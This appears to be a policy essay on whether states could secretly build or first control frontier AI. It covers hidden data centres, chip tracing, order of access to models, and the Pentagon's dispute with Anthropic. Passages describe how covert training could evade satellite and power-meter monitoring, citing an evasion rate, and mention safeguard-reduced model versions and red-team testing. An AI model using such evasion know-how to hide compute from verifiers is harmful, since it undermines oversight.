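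The money would be the easiest part to hide. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* reports that the US government discloses only the totals of its two intelligence budgets, which for fiscal year 2026 are $30.9 billion for military intelligence and $78.1 billion for national intelligence. The $3.5 billion for 100,000 chips is about 3% of the combined budget. The $21 billion is nearly a fifth, which would be hard to take from existing programmes without many officials noticing.

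The chips would leave records with their makers and buyers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory used with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper expects that researchers could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced. That is enough for two of the systems in the last column, so sales records can't rule out a secret programme. However, many of those chips probably belong to small, ordinary buyers, and a secret buyer would have to collect hundreds of thousands without any supplier, shipper or accountant revealing it.

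Staff would be harder to hide than chips. The economist Sebastien Laye observes in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that the most prominent researchers work in a few private laboratories, and that nearly all the leading teams trace back to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. If fifty of these people left for jobs they couldn't describe, their colleagues would notice. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

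Collecting data would leave the fewest traces, since anyone can quietly copy much of the public web, and a military has classified material that companies can't get. The military would lack the feedback that companies get from hundreds of millions of users. It could pay experts to write practice problems and grade answers, as the companies do, but each expert would then know a little about the project.

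### How well could it hide?

Research on hidden data centres comes mostly from people designing treaties to limit AI, who want to catch countries that cheat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. In the test they cite, a classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, though they caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and looks like any other air-conditioned container.

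Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. For example, the location of the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah is well known, and its power supply is reportedly 65 megawatts, enough for over 40,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, but the public doesn't know what it computes.

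Heat and electricity use are other possible signs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says the heat from computing hardware is difficult to mask and suggests that spies could look for hidden data centres in a rival's electricity records. But hundreds of declared data centres draw over 10 megawatts, as do many factories and cryptocurrency mines, so high electricity use alone would not be enough to identify a hidden data centre.

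A state that deliberately hides its data centre has a better chance of keeping it secret. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult, but that nobody can rule it out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says data centres that are underwater, or hidden in some other way with strong security, would be hard to find through images, supplier records and inspections.

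Teague and his colleagues think a cheating state would be less likely to hide its chips underwater than underground or in something that looked like an ordinary factory. Large clusters break down frequently, and technicians often have to fix the faults by hand, which would be harder underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

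The secret work could also take place inside a publicly known data centre. A cloud company might rent part of one to a military and describe the work as inference, meaning the use of a finished model. Someone with a power meter could probably detect training, because chips that are training a model together often work in step, which shows in the site's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the best attempt to disguise training escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day of monitoring, and needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. However, a military could refuse to let anyone install a meter.

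### What the lack of evidence shows

No public evidence shows that any military has a model better than the companies' best. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely a secret programme would be to leave evidence outsiders could find.

Suppose, to use made-up figures, that we start by giving a 5% chance to the existence of a secret programme that is ahead of the companies. Suppose also that if it existed, there would be an 80% chance of somebody having exposed it by now. Since nobody has, the chance falls to

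(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 1%

If the chance of exposure were only 20%, the same silence would bring the 5% down to just 4%.

For a gigawatt site with hundreds of leading researchers, the first calculation seems roughly right. Neighbours, electricity companies, chip suppliers and former colleagues would all have to miss it or keep quiet. The second calculation is closer for a 50-megawatt project in an existing classified building. Silence is weakest as evidence when the secret is an idea. Clifford Cocks needed no special equipment to find a practical method of public-key cryptography, and a government researcher could similarly discover a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. Someone would still have to train a large model to benefit from it, and the companies might find the same idea within a few years.

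The Pentagon's budget is also mild evidence against a large secret lead. According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, the 2027 request includes a procurement line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure that had no money in either of the two previous years. The Pentagon would have less need to ask for this if it already owned a frontier cluster. However, it could be asking for a second one, and one part of the Pentagon may not know what another has.

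A secret military lead in one narrow area is much more plausible than a secret lead in AI overall. A military could get a copy of a company's model, by contract or by theft, and train it further on classified material. This would take far fewer chips and staff than training a model from scratch. The military might then have the world's best system for breaking into foreign networks, for example, but it would not have gotten strong AI first, because companies would still be ahead at nearly everything else.

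### China and Russia

The same tests apply to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose main obstacle would be getting enough chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Pilz and colleagues found that China hosted about 15% of the AI supercomputing in their dataset in March 2025, compared with 75% for the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million AI chips to Chinese owners. A system with 455,000 chips would take about 40% of them, and Chinese companies would notice the shortage.

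In other ways, China could hide a programme more easily than the United States could. It generates about twice as much electricity, its government controls the press, and a researcher who talked to a reporter about a military project would risk prison. The lack of leaks from China is therefore weaker evidence against a secret programme than the lack of leaks from the United States.

The Special Competitive Studies Project says China has at least two national programmes that openly aim for AGI. It names two institutes in Beijing, one focused on basic research and the other on safe and controllable systems. Neither institute is part of the army. Laye's claim that the Chinese government directly oversees AI research is too simple, since DeepSeek, which makes some of China's best-known models, grew out of a hedge fund.

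The PLA usually gets AI through such companies. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, officials push civilian firms and universities to share technology with the armed forces. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to help the intelligence services when asked. If a Chinese company built strong AI, the PLA could therefore probably get access quickly, even if the company objected.

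Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 of the PLA's AI contracts from 2020 and found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded since 2010. The centre's larger 2025 study covered almost 2,900 contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were still among the biggest winners, but close to three-quarters of the suppliers with two or more contracts reported no state ownership.

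Chinese military researchers also adapt foreign models that anyone can download. In November 2024, Reuters described a paper by six researchers, two of them from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They built ChatBIT, an assistant for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions, by further training an early version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence forbids military use, but Meta has no practical way to enforce this against the PLA. The paper didn't say whether any unit was using ChatBIT.

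A year later, Reuters found DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025. Public tenders leave out secret purchases, and a paper about a prototype doesn't prove that soldiers use it. Still, an army with a much better model of its own would have less reason to seek DeepSeek's, unless its own model was too secret to give to ordinary units.

Good evidence about Russia is scarcer, but it also points to commercial technology. Russia's best-known language models come from the internet company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sberbank. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used a commercial Nvidia computing module to find its targets.

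## Who has had first access to the strongest models so far?

As far as the public knows, militaries and intelligence agencies mostly depend on the models that companies let them use. From 2022 to 2025, they usually got the strongest models months after the public did. In 2026, companies began giving some models to selected organisations first, reportedly including the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US defence department.

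### The order of access since 2022

In the table, "public release" means that anyone could use the model, even if they had to pay. The last column gives the time from public release to the first known military or intelligence access. These delays are upper limits, because an agency may have used a model secretly before anyone reported it.

| Model | Use inside the developer | First outside users | Public release | First known military or intelligence access | Delay |
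|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | From August 2022 | Invited testers, 2022; Bing users, February 2023 | 14 March 2023 | US intelligence agencies, May 2024 | Almost 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Earlier in 2024 | Britain's AI institute, before release | 20 June 2024 | US defence and intelligence agencies, November 2024 | 4½ months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Earlier in 2026 | About 40 organisations, April 2026 | None | NSA, spring 2026 (unnamed sources) | NSA ahead of the public |
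| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026 | Customers cleared by the US government, 26 June 2026 | Promised within weeks | None named | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Earlier in 2026 | Governments and trusted partners, announced 21 July 2026 | None announced | None named | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026 | Selected organisations, 3 September 2026 | Promised within days | None named | Unknown |
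| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Earlier in 2026 | Selected cybersecurity partners, 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | None named | Unknown |

Companies rarely disclose when their own staff start using a model. GPT-4 is the best-documented case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, about seven months before the public release. By the release, OpenAI's own programmers, salespeople and support staff were using it. Microsoft's customers also got it early, through the Bing search engine in February 2023, although Microsoft did not tell them it was GPT-4 until March.

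Early use of a model can help a company's engineers work faster. Google says that after its engineers began using Argon, they submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents, and the number of changes they had to undo fell by nearly a third (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). Google is selling Argon, and more code isn't necessarily more progress. But if the figures are roughly right, a few months of exclusive use are worth more to an AI company than to most customers, because it can use that time to build the next model.

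Intelligence agencies got GPT-4 in May 2024, when Microsoft opened a version for them on a cloud with no connection to the internet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached defence and intelligence agencies faster after its release, through the software company Palantir, whose systems they already used. These cases show that the delay depends partly on whether somebody has already built a secure system to run the model on, but two cases are too few to show that the delay was shrinking.

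### How the Pentagon got ChatGPT

OpenAI's terms banned military use of its models until January 2024. But Wired, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon was already trying the models in 2023 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which sold them on Microsoft's terms. It isn't clear which models it tried. If GPT-4 was one of them, the military got access less than ten months after the public, rather than almost fourteen.

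On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its whole workforce of three million soldiers and civilian staff, rather than just a few officials, access to commercial AI tools. At first it offered only Google's Gemini, which the public had been using for two years. More than a million people used the site within two months, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department). By the end of August 2026 the number was 1.7 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (2026).

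OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (9 February 2026) that ChatGPT would join the site. In June an OpenAI official expected this to happen in early July. The military version, ChatGPT Mil, arrived on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and 1,370 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, arrived the same day, although the Pentagon had agreed to add it the previous December.

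The 1,370 days are how long it took for a typical officer to get an approved version of ChatGPT at work after its public release in 2022. Some people in the armed forces had used it earlier. The Air Force's research laboratory, for example, was a customer in 2024.

Security checks took up much of the time. In *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026), a former defence official calls preparing a frontier model for the site "arduous". The Pentagon has to find computers to run it on, keep track of what each user may see, gather the data the model will work with, and anticipate what people will ask for. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds this environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Commercial customers have security checks too, but most can start using a model on the day it comes out.

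### A deadline of 30 days

Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, tried to shorten these delays in an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he ordered its digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Meeting this schedule is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the order the same way in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

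The memorandum's deadline starts at the public release, so even if every supplier met it, the military could still get a model up to 30 days after ordinary customers. The deadline also doesn't apply to a model that the developer never releases to the public, such as Mythos Preview.

ChatGPT Mil took almost seven times as long as the target, measured from OpenAI's announcement. This comparison is a little unfair, because adding a supplier to a secure site for the first time takes more work than updating a model that is already there. The time the Pentagon takes to install each new version will be a better test. OpenAI launched the first of these, GPT-6 Astra, three days after ChatGPT Mil.

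President Trump gave a similar order to the defence and intelligence agencies in June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told them to revise their buying procedures within 120 days. The stated aim was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to people working in national security. This is good evidence that ordinary national security staff were behind, because the order would make little sense if the agencies were generally ahead. Trump could still have left out a secret exception, and the memorandum does promise a classified annex.

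### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, and Anthropic argued that this made a wider release too dangerous. The company gave access to about 40 organisations and publicly named only 12 of them. Most of the 40 used the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

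The NSA was reportedly among the rest. In *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, Axios cited two unnamed sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview. One said other parts of the defence department were using it too, even though the department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not reply. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model. The agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it could have used the model for either purpose.

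The NSA's counterparts in Britain have said they can use Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, a civilian body in the science and technology ministry. This is better evidence than the report about the NSA because it comes from the agencies themselves. A civilian office got the technology from a company and passed access on to the intelligence agencies, which is the reverse of what one might expect from the Manhattan Project.

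The American agency reportedly left out, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a civilian body that helps protect banks, power plants and government offices from hackers. An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on what Mythos Preview could do, but two unnamed sources told Axios, in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, that the agency could not use the model. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff in the previous year, but it is unclear whether this explains its lack of access.

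Treasury officials were also still negotiating for access, and the White House budget office told interested agencies that it was looking into the matter. An unnamed official told Axios that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic's products (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). The official may have meant older models, so we can't infer that every intelligence agency had Mythos Preview.

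If the reports are right, the NSA, a military intelligence agency, had one of the world's strongest models while the public and several civilian departments did not. This is the best documented case of a defence body getting a frontier model before the public. Dozens of other organisations, many of them companies, also had access, and nobody has reported that the NSA got it before they did.

The NSA's access to Mythos may also have changed. The agency had reportedly been using the model despite an earlier decision to cut Anthropic off, but on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It is unclear from the article whether the ban exempts the NSA.

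### Who got GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon first

Other developers soon restricted their own launches. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers, after the Trump administration asked it to delay a wider release. OpenAI gave the government the customers' names, and the government gave its views on them, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it didn't want this to become the normal way to release models.

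The government therefore influenced who had access to Sol, and OpenAI had told officials about the model's abilities before the launch. Neither fact shows that the government could use the model itself, and no public list shows whether the first customers included a defence agency.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor describes the first users as businesses, which were to use their early access to fix weaknesses in their systems. Brockman says Astra may be AGI. If it is, the first outsiders known to have had AGI were companies and other organisations in a commercial access programme.

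Google used a similar procedure for Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, the model went first to cybersecurity partners in Google's Fairwind programme. Google vets these organisations, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell their access. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of suitable partners.

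US government agencies were also testing Argon before the wider release, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*. Google has not named a military user. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that Argon was generally available, so the first partners had it 13 days before developers, businesses and paying subscribers. People with free accounts still had to wait.

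### Office tools, classified networks and fewer refusals

A headline that the military has a new AI model can mean that clerks have a chatbot for routine work, analysts have a model on a classified network, or specialists have a version with fewer restrictions than the public one.

GenAI.mil is mostly an office tool. ChatGPT Mil is approved for sensitive but unclassified information, and the Department of War lists its uses as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Someone might use it to summarise a contract or compare two lists of spare parts. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they didn't want to use the site's models in combat, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much computing power and too good a connection for battlefield use. A tool like this could save a lot of staff time without giving the armed forces anything that a large civilian company lacks.

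Militaries can use models on classified networks for secret work, such as searching intercepted messages or planning an operation. Their advantage in this work comes from their data. An analyst who can ask a year-old model about secret satellite reports may learn more about an enemy than a member of the public with the newest model.

The Pentagon has made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks, according to garymarklevin's *AI and the DOD*. This is a personal newsletter, so it is a weak source for the details. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at a Pentagon university, also mentions Hegseth's plan to put Grok on classified and unclassified networks. There can be a delay between an agreement or plan and a working system, as there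 was with ChatGPT Mil.

Selected users are most likely to get ahead of the public through versions that refuse fewer requests. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for working attack software, and often add a separate program that blocks whatever gets through. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a larger model reviews risky conversations and can withhold the answer. A specialist whose version lacks some of these safeguards can do things that an ordinary customer can't, even when both use the same underlying model.

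National security customers have had models that refuse less often when handling classified material since at least June 2025, when Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models. In 2026 OpenAI gave versions of its GPT-5.6 models with relaxed safeguards to organisations that the US government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cheap model for finding and fixing software flaws, which it would offer only to governments and trusted partners.

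The 13-day lead on Argon therefore understates how long vetted specialists will stay ahead of the public in cybersecurity work. Google is keeping a version with looser restrictions on this work for specialists in the Fairwind programme, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*. Their lead has no planned end. But these specialists include people who protect hospitals and telephone networks, and there is no public evidence that soldiers got this version before them.

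Chinese soldiers can't join these programmes, but the contracts and tenders described earlier show that the Chinese military uses models anyone can download. It can start using those models on the same day as everyone else.

### Civilian testers

Some government officials test new models before release. The main testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. Both are civilian bodies that began under other names in 2023 and 2024.

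A developer typically gives the institute access to a nearly finished model days or weeks before the launch. The institute's staff test whether it can, for example, break into a practice network or help a novice with dangerous biology. They also try to talk the model into answering requests it should refuse. They send the results to the developer, which can strengthen the safeguards or delay the release, but doesn't have to.

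Britain's institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an updated version of that model and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 the American centre was reportedly testing Mythos Preview while CISA still had no access to it.

These testers often get a model before any commercial customer does, so civilian officials have sometimes been the first people in government to use it. But they have it for a short time and a narrow purpose, such as checking whether it can write attack software, and can't use it for the ordinary work of government. Defence staff can still learn from the tests. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force on national security risks that included people from the Pentagon and the NSA.

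Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, would give the government a longer head start. Trump asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the federal government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. The order rules out using the framework to create compulsory licences. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

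The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, a defence official, decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and others. However, the access is for "the Federal Government", which could mean the Commerce Department's testers, the NSA, or both. The order also limits how the government may use the models, to protect the developers' secrets.

If Google had used the full 30 days for Argon, federal agencies could have started on 31 August, 30 days before the Fairwind partners and 43 days before paying customers. That would be a real advantage for an agency that wanted to repair its networks before criminals had the same tool. It would be a smaller advantage over a rival AI company, which might have a nearly equal model, since the leading American developers have been at most about two months apart.

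### Are restricted releases changing the order?

Developers' own staff have had first access in every case. Their lead was about seven months with GPT-4 and has not been published for later models. Outside testers and commercial partners usually came next, then the public. Public evidence suggests that military and intelligence agencies came last until 2026. They got GPT-4 almost 14 months after the public (or less than ten, if the Pentagon's 2023 trials included it) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet four and a half months after.

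Restricted releases have changed the public's place in the order of access more than the military's. Selected organisations now get some of the strongest models days or weeks before the public, and others that the public may never get. Governments are often among them, but so are banks, software companies and telephone networks. The worldwide reading of the claim requires a defence establishment to get access before every civilian organisation except the developer, and no known case, including Mythos Preview, meets that requirement.

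The June order could produce such a case if a developer gave a model to the NSA alone for the 30 days. This would require only the developer's agreement, not a law or a takeover. The developer's engineers would still have had the model before the NSA, and most of the Pentagon's three million staff would probably still be waiting for a version that had passed the security checks.

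## Could a state take control of strong AI before or as it arrives?

A state could be the first to control strong AI by taking over the company that builds it. Several authors have predicted something like this. In 2026 American officials tried several ways of controlling AI companies, which provides a limited test of the prediction.

### From military advantage to state control

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong compared a future race for AI with the race for nuclear weapons. With one step added, their argument runs like this:

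1. AI that can do AI research may greatly speed up technical progress.
2. A state that alone had such AI for a few months could therefore get many generations of technology ahead of its rivals, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear power safely.
3. States that see this will want to control any system that could start the speed-up, either to use the advantage or to deny it to a rival.
4. States have the power to take control of companies on their territory.
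5. Therefore, a state will probably control strong AI by the time it arrives, or soon afterwards.

Step 4 is an addition to Shulman and Armstrong's argument, which didn't need it because they mostly imagined states building AI in their own laboratories. The first reader to comment on their summary rightly asked whether a race between corporations also deserved consideration.

They don't think drones or other AI weapons would upset the balance of power by themselves, because a state that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They see the danger in faster progress, because the faster it is, the more a lead is worth. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a six-month lead is worth five years at the old pace. But the leading American developers are at most about two months apart, which at that speed is worth only 20 months, hardly enough for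 a state to disarm Russia. If progress becomes a hundred times as fast, two months is worth almost 17 years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and new weapons would still need factories and tests, which are harder to speed up than software.

In a 2019 *New York Times* article, Peter Thiel called AI a military technology and predicted that generals would be the first to use the new machine-learning tools. His claim was narrower than people sometimes suggest, because he meant ordinary tools for recognising images and analysing data, and he told readers to set science fiction aside. He criticised Google for opening an AI laboratory in China while giving up a Pentagon contract. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. His prediction looks wrong so far for language models, since the public had GPT-4 months before any known military user. Even if it had come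 true, it would be weak evidence about who will control strong AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction is much closer to the claim that militaries would get strong AI first. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, a deadline that hasn't passed yet. He thought it absurd that the state would leave superintelligence to a start-up, which he believed couldn't protect its secrets from Chinese spies. He expected the developers to join more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement like the Pentagon's with the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred researchers then to move to a secure site.

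Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, suspects that unstated military motives also drive the race. This is plausible but hard to test, because a government without such motives would also say nothing about them.

Officials' demands on companies are better evidence of what the officials believe. A general who thinks AI is a useful product will want to buy it on good terms, while one who believes step 2 will also want to decide what the company trains next and prevent anyone else from getting the result.

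### What American law permits

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President broad powers to influence industry for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). Officials can use it to put the government's orders ahead of other customers' and to allocate scarce supplies. They might, for example, make a cloud company rent its chips to the Pentagon first. It is much less clear that they could use it to make a company change its product or drop its conditions.

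The Act once also let the government requisition property, but Nicastro (2024) notes in testimony to Congress that this power lapsed in June 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore probably need a new law.

Export controls let the Commerce Department stop a company from giving certain technology to foreigners, even those inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in a California office. Officials can use these controls to cut people off from a model, but not to tell the developer what to build.

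When someone applies for a patent, a defence agency can ask the patent office for a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to publish the invention. Thousands of these orders are in force. They would probably cover few of the most valuable AI secrets, because a company that wants to hide a training method can choose not to apply for a patent.

One law also lets the US defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems in order to reduce the risk of sabotage by an adversary (Mayer Brown, 2026). This is nearly the opposite of taking control of the supplier's technology, but officials can use it as a threat.

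The table arranges the forms of control from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form of control | What officials could decide | What the developer would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Only what the developer goes along with | Everything |
| Ordinary contract | How the state uses its own copy, within the agreed terms | Almost everything else |
| Soft nationalisation, through rules, export controls, security requirements and threats | Who may use a model, when it comes out and who may work on it | What to train and how, unless the rules cover that too |
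| Part ownership | Whatever the voting rights allow | Often almost everything |
| Full ownership or seizure | Everything | What officials delegate |

Part ownership may bring very little control. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but no seat on its board.

To control an AI developer, a state must make at least half of the developer's important decisions. These include what to train, which safeguards to add, when to release a model, who may use it, for what purposes, and how to protect it from theft. Counting all six equally is crude, because what to train matters more than when to release it, but it gives us a test we can apply to events.

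### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

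Amodei (2026) gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's whole life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

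The restrictions were in the contract, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude. The Pentagon could have ignored them undetected, so the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide how Claude was used.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said that suppliers would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone who worked with the department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

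Amodei refused in public two days later. He called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. Both can be true, since a supplier that may refuse to serve you is more dangerous the more you need it. But Hegseth could hardly have banned Claude and forced Anthropic to supply it at the same time.

He chose the ban. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label under two separate laws. The Defense Production Act remained a threat. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the announcement and told the company that the two sides were "very close".

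Because two laws were involved, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and it got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a proper chance to respond first. The court also found that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to sabotage by an "adversary".

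On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the label under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This law refers to "any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product, and the majority held that the government didn't need to show bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought the government did need to show it. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises this second conclusion as inconsistent with the California court's findings.

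By then the government had conceded that Anthropic couldn't access Claude once the military had installed it. But according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could still constrain military operations, for example if the model refused a task. If the majority was right, a military that buys a model, on any terms, leaves some control with whoever trained it, and would have to direct the training too if it wanted full control.

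On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products under the second law, but the California court's injunction blocks it from using the first.

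Supporters of the Pentagon have a reasonable concern that an essential supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). According to MeriTalk, seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling would let any administration punish any company that fell out of favour. Both sides can be right, because a government can have a good reason to drop a supplier and still do it in a way that frightens all the others.

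None of this gave the defence establishment control of half the important decisions about Claude. The Pentagon asked to control only one of the six, what Claude could be used for, and only for copies that it and its contractors would run. Anthropic didn't agree even to that, although other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Hegseth asked for a say in what Anthropic would train next. He behaved like a customer with unusual powers who was very angry about the terms, which is not what step 3 predicts. Officials who believed that Anthropic might soon give someone a decisive military advantage would have had little reason to stop doing business with it.

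### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The strongest use of state power over an AI company in 2026 was an export-control directive from a civilian department. Anthropic received it on 12 June, and it covered the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on sale to the public. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and fewer customers had it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

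The directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, but it didn't order a complete shutdown. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

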